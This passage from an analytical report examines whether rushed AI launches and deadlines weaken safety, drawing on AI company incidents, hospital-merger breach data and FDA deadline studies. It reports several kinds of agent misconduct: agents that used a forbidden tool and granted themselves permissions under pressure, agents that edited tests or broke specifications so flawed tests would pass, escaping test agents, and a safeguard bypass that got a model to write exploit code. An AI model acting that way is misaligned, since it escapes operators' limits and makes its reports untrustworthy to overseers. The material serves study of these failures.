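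The evidence for a slower effect on safety work is better. Sutskever and Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return, according to the Washington Post article, and OpenAI announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch. The team had therefore been without one of its two leaders for about six months. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then moved the team's members to other parts of the company.

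More departures followed that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August; Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October; and Lilian Weng, a vice-president responsible for safety research, left in November. Each could have objected with some authority to a launch. A new head of safety usually needs time to learn which warnings matter and to earn enough trust to stop a launch.

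The five days were probably not the only cause of all this. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. Pressure to meet those dates could have driven people out under any board. If so, it caused both the haste and the departures, and a later failure at OpenAI would be hard to trace to either. The departures were also spread over a year, too long for the company to treat as a brief period of special alert. A practical response is to name a deputy for anyone whose approval a launch requires, before that person leaves.

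### The Pentagon's Friday deadline

In late February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company had until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by the New Yorker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. On the Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another supplier.

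OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had started the talks by contacting Altman at least two days earlier. "I needed to hurry and find alternatives," Michael recalled. The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic had also put time pressure on the Pentagon itself, and then on OpenAI.

By the following Monday evening, Altman was renegotiating the contract. In a memo quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, he wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". New wording would forbid the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data that the government can buy, such as phone location records. It would also bar intelligence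 agencies such as the National Security Agency from using the service without a separate change to the contract. Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar guarantees in its own talks, so OpenAI had left known points of dispute for later.

The damage was mostly to OpenAI's reputation. Many of its employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, one of its researchers wrote that the deal was not worth it, and Claude reached the top of Apple's app chart for the first time. None of the reports describes the Pentagon using OpenAI's models for surveillance in the few days before the changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the new wording was significantly better on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other lawyers doubted that OpenAI could enforce it.

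OpenAI could repair some of the mistake because a contract can be changed when both sides agree. But its position was weaker than before signing, because it now depended on the Pentagon's willingness to reopen the text. A customer that wants concessions has a good reason to set a short deadline, especially if it can turn to a competitor. By contrast, a company can usually move a launch date it set itself.

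Anthropic faced the same Friday deadline and kept two limits it already had. Refusing took courage and lost it government business, but it did not require drafting new terms in two days. Although Altman had publicly supported the same limits, he still had to turn them into contract language quickly. A company that settles such wording when it is not under pressure can use it when a deadline comes.

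There is also a case for what OpenAI did. Altman said the company was trying to "de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome", and OpenAI argued that its deal had better safeguards than Anthropic's. If a quick agreement had calmed the dispute, it might have benefited the whole industry, even with a rather sloppy first draft. But Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic anyway, so the agreement had little apparent benefit for the industry.

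### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's next crisis with the government came three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to cut off access immediately for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

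The reason appears to have been the report from Amazon's researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit code.

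If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, since an attacker could have used another model, and a few days of comparing models would have shown this. But most of what is known about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order. Officials also had to decide when they could not be sure how far the trick extended, about a product that Anthropic says was available to hundreds of millions of people. If the trick had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, attackers could have used it while officials studied the problem, whereas a temporary shutdown could at least be reversed.

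The shutdown also left organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software without it for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. Neither side has published an estimate of the harm the interruption caused.

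Under pressure, Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic regarded the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so by its own account the filter made the product less useful to honest users while barely hindering attackers. The ban on foreign employees may also have disrupted work on the safeguards, since some of them could have been involved in it.

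Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass would have to be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A government and a company could still disagree about the score, but testers could investigate each of the four criteria. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the June report would have scored low on at least the first.

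### What a deadline can be good for

Companies could avoid hurried launches by setting later dates, or none, but delay has drawbacks. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so releasing it widely gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. That chance may shrink as models get better at attacking. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. The two weeks without Mythos 5 are a small example of the drawbacks of waiting.

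The trade-off can be written down. Extra testing is worth the delay if

fall in the chance of serious harm × size of the harm > days of delay × benefit per day of having the model out

Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost the public $10 million a day in lost benefits, or $140 million in total. To justify that delay, the testing would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion harm by at least 14 percentage points, which is a large reduction for two weeks of testing. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.14 points would be enough. (OpenAI's own definition of a catastrophic risk starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars.) The figures in this example are invented, but they suggest that a company could sensibly launch a more flattering chatbot on schedule and still hold back a model that might help someone make a weapon. A company deciding for itself will tend to launch too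 early, because it collects much of the benefit while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

A release deadline can also improve testing. Without a May launch date, OpenAI's testers might never have held dry runs for GPT-4o or agreed on a fallback version. A team with no deadline can keep adding tests that reveal nothing new. Some faults appear only in use. The flattering update, for example, passed its pre-launch checks but failed within two days of release.

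A company short of time can also launch with stricter filters and relax them later. OpenAI says its safeguards for hacking requests block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity on GPT-5.6 Sol as on earlier models, and that it plans to reduce the trouble this causes for honest users. Those users then bear part of the burden of the missing test time, because the filters refuse some of their reasonable requests. That may be an acceptable tradeoff if the filters work, but they don't prevent faults like the one in the flattering update, where the model gave bad answers to innocent requests.

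### Why the record shows so little harm

Most of the evidence of haste comes from people who were unhappy about it. Three spoke to reporters about GPT-4o and eight about the tests in 2025, while colleagues who thought they had enough time had little reason to do so. Companies tend to understate haste in their own statements. OpenAI's accounts of the update that made its model flatter users and of the Pentagon deal are more believable than most because they admit mistakes, but the company wrote both after the public had complained.

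When a safety test is not run, it is hard to tell whether skipping it caused harm, because there is no record of what it would have found. Apollo might have found nothing wrong with Claude Opus 4.6, or it might have found a serious fault that has since caused trouble nobody has traced back to it. Harm from a missed test could also take months to appear, and by then OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have released another model and changed the old one.

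The small number of launches adds to the problem. Suppose frontier companies had made 12 clearly hurried launches, and no catastrophe had followed any of them. The chance of a catastrophe per hurried launch could still be as high as about 25%, by the rule of thumb for events that have never happened. Hardly anyone thinks it is that high, but 12 launches are too few to rule it out. There are also too few unhurried launches for a comparison to show that haste raises the risk.

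OpenAI has not named any deadline for the flattering update, the case with the best evidence of a harmful product. GPT-4o's original launch has the best evidence of compressed testing, but its link to any harm is still only an allegation. These two cases are too few, and harm is too poorly reported, to conclude that deadlines are harmless.

Companies could improve the record with little effort by publishing, for every launch, how long they planned to test, how long they did test, which checks they dropped and which faults were found in the following 90 days. After 30 or 40 launches, researchers could see whether those with shortened testing had more faults. Drug regulators already keep such records, and researchers have used them to compare medicines approved just before a deadline with those approved at other times.

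## Statistical studies: attack timing, mergers and approval deadlines

Unlike the AI case reports, records in some other fields also cover times when nothing went wrong. US hospitals must report data breaches to the government year-round, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a record of every drug it has approved, including the many that never caused trouble. Researchers have used these records to compare suspected windows of vulnerability with ordinary periods. Security firms also publish figures on when attacks happen, but these require more caution to interpret.

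### Ransomware at weekends

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Semperis (2025), a company that sells protection for login systems, surveyed about 1,500 security professionals in ten countries and reported that ransomware attackers had targeted 52% of organisations on a weekend or holiday. At those times, 78% of companies cut staffing in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, by at least half, and 6% leave it empty. Asked why, 62% of organisations cited work-life balance, 47% said the business was closed, and 29% did not think anyone would attack them.

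The 52% means little without knowing how many days are weekends or holidays. A year has 104 weekend days, and about ten public holidays bring the total to 31% of days. The formula for the relative rate then gives:

(0.52 ÷ 0.31) ÷ (0.48 ÷ 0.69) ≈ 2.4

A weekend day or holiday would therefore have about 2.4 times as many attacks as a working day. This holds only if each answer represents a single attack, and Semperis describes the figure inconsistently. The press release applies it to all the organisations surveyed, while Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) applies it in one place to attacks and in another to respondents who had suffered one. Suppose every victim had been attacked twice and answered yes if either attack fell on a weekend or holiday. With attacks spread evenly over the calendar, 52% would still answer yes (1 − 0.69²). The 52% figure is therefore compatible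 both with a relative rate of 2.4 and with no weekend effect.

Records from incident response, the work of helping victims during and after an attack, are better evidence because the times come from computer logs instead of people's memories. Sophos, another security firm, reported in 2025 that attackers had released 83% of the ransomware in its cases from the previous year outside the victim's business hours. A high share is expected, because most hours of the week are outside business hours. For a business open from eight to six on weekdays, they make up 70% of the week, and the relative rate is about 2.1. For one open 40 hours a week, it is about 1.5. In an earlier report, on the first half of 2023, Sophos found that 43% of ransomware attacks were detected on a Friday or Saturday. The relative rate is 1.9, although picking the two busiest days after seeing the data will always produce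 some excess.

Sophos also sells security services, and it sees only the attacks on its own clients. Still, its logs and the survey together are better evidence of a real effect than the survey alone. The logs suggest that attackers release ransomware perhaps twice as often at night and on weekends as in working hours, which is a good reason to keep somebody on duty at those times but not a reason to neglect security during the working week.

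The figures also cover only the timing of an attack's last step. Ransomware gangs often spend days inside a network before they lock any files, and they can choose when to lock them. A team that checks its alerts properly during the week could therefore stop some weekend attacks before any files are locked. Lower weekend staffing could also explain the weekend excess, even if attackers tried equally often every day. If a full team stopped half of the weekday attempts and a smaller weekend team stopped none, twice as many attacks per day would succeed at weekends.

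How much of this applies to an AI company depends on what the attacker wants. Ransomware victims notice the attack as soon as they can't open their files, so a gang benefits from a few hours when nobody is there to respond. A saboteur who wants to wreck a training run benefits in the same way. Someone stealing model weights would prefer that nobody ever noticed, and might choose a busy weekday, when a large flow of data looks less unusual. Nobody chooses when an accident involving AI agents happens, but a skeleton team would presumably be slower to deal with it. At OpenAI in summer 2026, all three security alerts about the escaping test agents came at weekends, and the staff on duty handled one of them well and one badly.

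Semperis also reports that 60% of attacks came after a major corporate event, meaning a stock market listing, a merger or acquisition, or a round of layoffs. Of the companies attacked after such an event, 54% said it was a merger or acquisition, so such deals preceded roughly a third of all the attacks.

This figure has no baseline. The announcement doesn't define how long "after" lasts, and large companies buy other companies or lay people off quite often. If the companies in the survey spent 20% of their time in the aftermath of such an event, the attack rate during those periods would be 6 times the rate at other times. If they spent 60% of their time that way, the events would make no difference to the rate. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director who advises Semperis, says that mergers create distraction and confusion about who is in charge. That is plausible, but testing it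 requires a comparison with companies that are not merging or have not merged yet.

### Hospitals before and after a merger

Clement (2023) made such a comparison in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, where M&A stands for mergers and acquisitions. Clement matched a commercial database of hospital mergers with the breach reports that hospitals filed with the US health department from 2010 to 2022, then used the signing date recorded for each deal to look at the year before and the year after.

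Comparing hospitals that merged with hospitals that never did would be misleading, because the two groups differ in ways that could affect security. *M&A and Cybersecurity Risk*, a study of mergers in general, found that firms with low cybersecurity risk are more likely to take part in mergers. Firms that merge may therefore start out safer than others, which could hide a real increase in risk around a merger.

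Clement instead compared each merging hospital with hospitals that signed their own merger at least two years later. For a deal signed on 31 July 2010, the window runs from July 2009 to July 2011, and the comparison group is the hospitals in deals signed on or after 31 July 2012. All of these hospitals merge at some point, and both groups are observed over the same two years, so a national wave of hacking would affect both. The main difference is that only one group is merging during the window. Clement repeated this for every deal and combined the results, a method known as stacked difference-in-differences.

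| Type of breach and period | Hospitals merging later | Merging hospitals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches, both years | 3.2% | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| Insider misconduct, both years | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Hacking, both years | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5 |
| Hacking, year before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% | 10 |
| Hacking, year after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% | 3 |

Each percentage is the chance that a hospital in the group reported such a breach. After adjusting for hospital size, profits and other characteristics, Clement estimates an overall increase of 4.2 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 7.3 points, so the increase is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

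Nearly all of the increase comes from hacking. The small rise in insider misconduct could easily be chance, which is surprising, since a merger might be expected to make staff resentful and careless. However, Clement's category includes both employees who sell medical records and paper files recycled without being shredded, so an increase in deliberate theft by insiders could go unnoticed among the accidents.

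### Publicity or incompatible systems

Hackers might attack merging hospitals more often for two reasons. First, news of a merger can attract them, because a hospital that can afford to buy another can probably afford a ransom, and one break-in may give access to both organisations. Second, joining two computer systems can create weaknesses as staff move patient records, connect networks and hand over access rights.

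Clement separates these explanations by date. Staff can't start combining the systems until the parties have signed, so incompatible systems can't explain the tenfold difference in the year before signing. Clement argues that the news caused that difference, and attributes the threefold difference in the following year to the work of joining the systems.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Hackers still know about a merger after it is signed, so publicity could account for some of the later attacks. Incompatible systems can't explain attacks in the year before signing, but publicity isn't the only other explanation. Clement mentions that a technology chief who expects to lose the job may stop fixing problems, and that outside auditors who inspect a hospital's systems give hackers more people to trick into revealing passwords. Both problems weaken the hospital's defences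 without making it a more attractive target, so a quieter announcement would not help much.

The difference between buyers and the hospitals being bought gives a little more support to the idea that money attracts hackers. Among buyers, the chance of a breach rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Among the hospitals being bought, it rose from 0.9% to 2.5%, but after adjustment that increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

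Clement also dates a breach by when the hospital reported it, not when it happened. If hospitals took months to investigate, some attacks from before the signing would appear in the year after, and the early increase would be larger than it looks. But reports could increase without any increase in hacking if a buyer's inspectors discovered an old breach or lawyers insisted on reporting it before the deal closed.

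Clement replies that ransomware accounts for more than a third of the early increase and is hard to hide, so hospitals can't have been delaying reports of those cases. The check is sensible, but the numbers are small: with all adjustments, the early rise in ransomware is 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.8. Clement also looked for a sudden jump in reports around the signing date and found none, though the data don't rule out deliberate delays.

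The results for 2018 to 2022 are harder to interpret. Hacking rose by 10.7 points in one half of the window and by only 0.7 in the other, but the labels are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so nearly all the increase comes after the signing in one table and before it in the other. The text doesn't resolve this, because one passage attributes the increase to the period after signing and another to the period before. The paper therefore can't be used to decide between publicity and incompatible systems as explanations for the most recent years. The overall increase in hacking does not depend on the labels.

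Clement also assumes that the timing of a merger is more or less random, because it depends on lawyers, inspections and regulators. Clement could not test this with the data. A hospital that is running out of money might sell itself quickly and also cut its security budget, and it would then have had more breaches that year even without a buyer. This concern is less serious because, when Clement analyzed deals for struggling hospitals separately, breaches rose somewhat less in those deals than in the others.

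### A window of several years

Clement chose a two-year window partly for convenience, and other evidence in the paper suggests a merger affects security for longer. Google searches about the deals typically grew fastest 17 months before signing, and in a quarter of cases at least 27 months before. Hackers who read the news would often have known about a merger before Clement's window began. Some hospitals in the comparison group may also have already been in the news, which would make the measured effect of publicity too small.

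The end of the window is just as vague. Clement cites a study of one large hospital merger in which only a third of the acquired hospitals had switched to the buyer's medical record system after three years. When Clement extended the window to three years after the signing, breaches were still 3.5 percentage points more common among the merging hospitals. A hospital can't keep its staff on special alert for four years, so it would do better to finish joining the systems sooner, or to keep them separate until it can join them properly.

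Deals in which the buyer has no hospital systems of its own offer a rough test of this advice. Clement found 76 such purchases by private equity firms and property trusts. They had seven breaches in the two-year window, all from misconduct and none from hacking. This is what one would expect if hackers got in through badly joined systems, but 76 deals are too few to be sure. At the average rate for merging hospitals, about two of them would have reported a hack, and there would still be about a 13% chance that none did.

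*Merger and acquisition, firm‐level cybersecurity risk, and research and development intensity* (2024) examined US firms from 2007 to 2018 and found that mergers go with higher cybersecurity risk beyond hospitals too. The risk rose when firms acquired intangible assets, such as software and patents, but not when they acquired tangible ones, such as factories. An AI company's most valuable assets are its model weights and code, which are intangible, so a merger between two AI companies would clearly be the riskier kind.

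AI companies rarely merge, but they often connect their systems to those of cloud providers, contractors and launch partners, so the lesson about joined systems probably applies to them too. The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission got in through a contractor's systems. The lesson about publicity applies less well. Hackers may first hear of an obscure hospital because of a merger, but everyone who might steal from OpenAI or Anthropic already knows that they have something worth stealing. Attackers can still learn from a launch announcement which model to look for and which partners have it.

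The tenfold ratio is so high partly because the rate in the comparison group is tiny, and a few more cases there would have reduced it a lot. Even in the year before signing, about 98.6% of merging hospitals reported no hack. For a hospital manager deciding how much to spend on security, the extra 1.3 hacks per 100 hospitals (about 2 after adjustment), multiplied by the damage each one does, is a more useful figure than the ratio.

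### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A window of vulnerability can also open because the people in charge are short of time. The best statistics on this come from drug approval. Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. Under a law passed that year, manufacturers pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire reviewers. In return, it has to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, originally 12 months for most drugs and six months for the most urgent ones. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

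Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues explain in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (2007) why review deadlines should make approvals bunch together. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, the FDA can still meet its target by finishing soon. By the thirteenth month it has missed the target, and approving the drug within a few weeks helps its record no more than approving it half a year later. So reviewers have a strong reason to hurry just before the deadline and much less just after it.

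Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first results on safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times, CTV News reported. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons as other drugs did, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. (For rare events, the odds are close to the probability.) They also had 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The group included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

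The interval from 1.3 to 27.8 is so wide that the data fit a slight increase in withdrawals about as well as a very large one. Drug withdrawals are rare, so even a study of several hundred drugs depends on a handful of cases, and misclassifying any one of them could change the result a great deal.

### The FDA's objection

The FDA disputed this and published its own figures. CTV News reported that in those figures, last-minute approvals left the market slightly more often than other drugs, but by a margin that could be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, who was in charge of drugs at the agency, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", and pointed out that it could always refuse. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new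 drugs at or just before the deadline.

That July, Carpenter rechecked the data and conceded part of the point. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes a 151-page memo in which Carpenter admitted having "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but accused the FDA of missing "a whole bunch" itself. Carpenter also put the raw data online. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives further figures that extend the data to 2007.

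| Version of the data | Severe problems, approved near deadline | Severe problems, other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

A severe problem means a withdrawal or a black-box warning. The difference remained after both revisions, but the ratio fell by more than half, so the original result overstates the danger. The corrected version covers 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 226 others, which implies about 13 severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, missing four or five warnings was a serious mistake. The corrected gap of 10 percentage points is still unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 18 points.

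Throckmorton's remark is hard to reconcile with these data, in which only 28% of the drugs count as near the deadline. The two sides may have measured from different dates. Carpenter measures from the date a manufacturer first submits a drug. If the FDA asks for more evidence, the manufacturer can resubmit, and the FDA then has a new deadline for the resubmission. An approval in month 20 would be late by Carpenter's measure but could be on time by the FDA's.

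Drugs that the FDA approves early are probably the easy cases, with strong evidence and few side effects. Many of those it approves late have been through a second round of questions. Drugs approved just before the first deadline are harder cases than the early ones and have had less scrutiny than the late ones, so they might have had more problems even if nobody had hurried. But a reviewer with no deadline could have asked for a second round on these drugs too, so the deadline may have caused some of the difference.

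### The larger study

Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the chance of approval had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the 1992 law, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. For ordinary drugs, there was a peak in month 12 under the first law, and approvals in month ten became much more likely after Congress moved the deadline to ten months. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

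The safety results cover 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. The confidence intervals implied by the standard errors are about 1.5 to 32 and 1.2 to 8.7, so the extra data did little to reduce the uncertainty. These drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued particular doses of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

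Because the drugs may have differed to begin with, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the manufacturer's experience, the urgency of the review and the number of existing treatments, and compared drugs that were alike in these respects. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had taken equally long to approve before the 1992 law, when there was no deadline. This last comparison is the most helpful, because a drug that takes 11 months is probably a middling case in either period. It supported the main result. The study is still observational, and the researchers acknowledge that some unmeasured difference between the drugs could explain part of the result.

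*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticized the larger study. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the first study. Overall, the deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs and probably made some of the approvals worse, though nobody has a good measure of how much worse.

### What gets lost in the last weeks

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the final stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than other drugs to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Those approved just before the deadline may have been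 even less likely to do so, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

If this is right, the FDA may often have been correct to approve a drug but given it the wrong warnings. That is less alarming than approving a dangerous drug, and easier to prevent, because the agency could start work on the label and the committee meeting earlier. AI companies also tend to leave similar tasks until last, such as writing the system card, hearing from outside testers and letting a review board study the results. OpenAI's reviewers got little time with the GPT-4o results because their review came last.

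Carpenter and colleagues also describe the FDA's lopsided incentives. A missed deadline is visible immediately and certain to be penalized, while a bad approval may not come to light for years, if ever, and it may then be unclear who was at fault. AI companies face similar incentives when they launch a product. A company that postpones a launch loses customers that week, while a weak safety test may have no visible consequences at all.

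The comparison with AI companies is loose in other respects. The FDA reviews other companies' products and makes nothing from their sales, while an AI company testing its own model profits from a favourable result. The FDA also has months for a review, while outside testers of an AI model sometimes have days. Both differences suggest haste could do more damage at an AI company. But unlike the FDA, an AI company can usually move its own deadline. It can also withdraw a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering update.

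### Deadlines that nobody set

Companies choose most of their own launch dates, so it matters whether informal deadlines have the same effect as legal ones. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays, even where no rule or bonus rewards them for it. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had hurried most. Cohen, Gurun and Li call this "desk-clearing", meaning that people like to finish outstanding work before a natural break.

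This result strengthens the case against deadlines because it comes from several countries and doesn't depend on how anyone defines the FDA's review clock. The end of a month also has no medical meaning, so unusually risky drugs are less likely to be ready then by coincidence. But regulators may leave difficult decisions until the end of the month, in which case the drugs approved then would differ from the others. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and whether doctors report reactions.

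For an AI company, the equivalent would be a launch in the last week of a quarter, before the Christmas holidays or on the eve of a competitor's event. Staff can feel pressure to meet such a date even if nobody imposes it. A manager could check for desk-clearing by plotting the company's safety approvals by day of the month, and would need no confidential information from anyone else.

### How many launches a similar study would need

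Nobody has yet repeated Carpenter's drug analysis for AI models, and the small number of launches would make it difficult. If severe faults were as common as in the corrected drug data, affecting 15% of hurried launches and 5% of unhurried ones, researchers would need about 140 launches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The frontier companies together might take years to make 280 launches. Minor faults would be much easier to study. If they affected 60% of hurried launches and 20% of unhurried ones, about 45 launches in total would be enough.

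Launches also differ from one another more than drug approvals do. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, so a problem that appears five years later can be traced to the drug the agency approved. A company may change a model several times in its first few months, so a fault that users find in the third month may come from an update rather than the original release. Researchers would have to record which version had the fault and how long testers had spent on it.

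The 2008 study's recommendation doesn't depend on settling these questions. As quoted in Psychiatric Times, it was that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as quick without adding to the risk. This may be too optimistic, since the 1992 law brought in more staff and deadlines together, and it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from each. An AI company could find out more directly by giving some launches extra testers and others extra days, then comparing the test results.

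## Experiments: pressure on AI agents and safeguards placed at critical moments

No AI company has published a comparison like that for its launches, but researchers have put AI agents under pressure and counted how often the agents broke the rules. Agents now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, so pressure could affect an agent's decisions as well as a manager's. The best evidence on whether extra care at a critical moment prevents harm comes from hospitals.

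### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents running on 12 models two tools for the same job, one safe and the other easier to use but dangerous. The agent's instructions named the dangerous tool, forbade its use and described the harm it would do. In one scenario, an agent that needed to read a system's logs could do so by giving itself permissions it was not supposed to have. All the tools were simulated, so no real system was at risk.

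The safe tool never worked. An agent that called it correctly got an error message and an explanation that the fault lay elsewhere in the system. The agent could then try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gave up, a new round began with a message that added pressure. A run could include 12 of these messages, each stronger than the last, with later ones coming from more senior people. In the runs that tested time pressure, the messages set deadlines ranging from more than six months away to less than an hour. Other runs applied pressure through money, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent itself or hints that nobody was checking.

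| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | With pressure, all kinds | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Misuse was therefore about 2.5 times as common with pressure as without it, but the two figures cover different numbers of chances to misbehave. The figure without pressure comes from the first round only, while the figure with pressure counts any misuse in up to 13 rounds, during which the safe tool kept failing. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of first rounds. If that rate had applied to every round independently, 46.5% of its runs would have included misuse by the end (1 − 0.953¹³). The figure in the table is 46.1%,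 so repetition alone could account for the whole increase.

It can't explain every model's results. Gemini 2.0 Flash misused the tool in 3.7% of first rounds, then in about 28% of the remaining runs after the first and mildest message. GPT-4o's rate also jumped to about 11% after that message, then fell back. So the messages probably had an effect, but a neutral request to carry on might have had the same one, and Sehwag and colleagues did not test this.

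The experiment isolates the effect of deadlines even less well, because the messages about time also described the losses a delay would cause and demanded more frequent progress reports. Average misuse under time pressure was 46.4%, within a narrow range from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial pressure. Either a deadline works much like any other kind of pressure, or the agents were mostly reacting to the repeated tool failures and repeated requests from a boss that all the runs had in common.

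### Tests that no honest program can pass

A newer experiment points towards repeated failure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one program had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also learned that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote a program that broke the specification to pass the faulty test.

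Some agents worked without pressure. Others read that they had already failed repeatedly and been criticised for it, or that they faced shutdown. Half of each group also read that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

| Model | Cheated, no mention of an auditor | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
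| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

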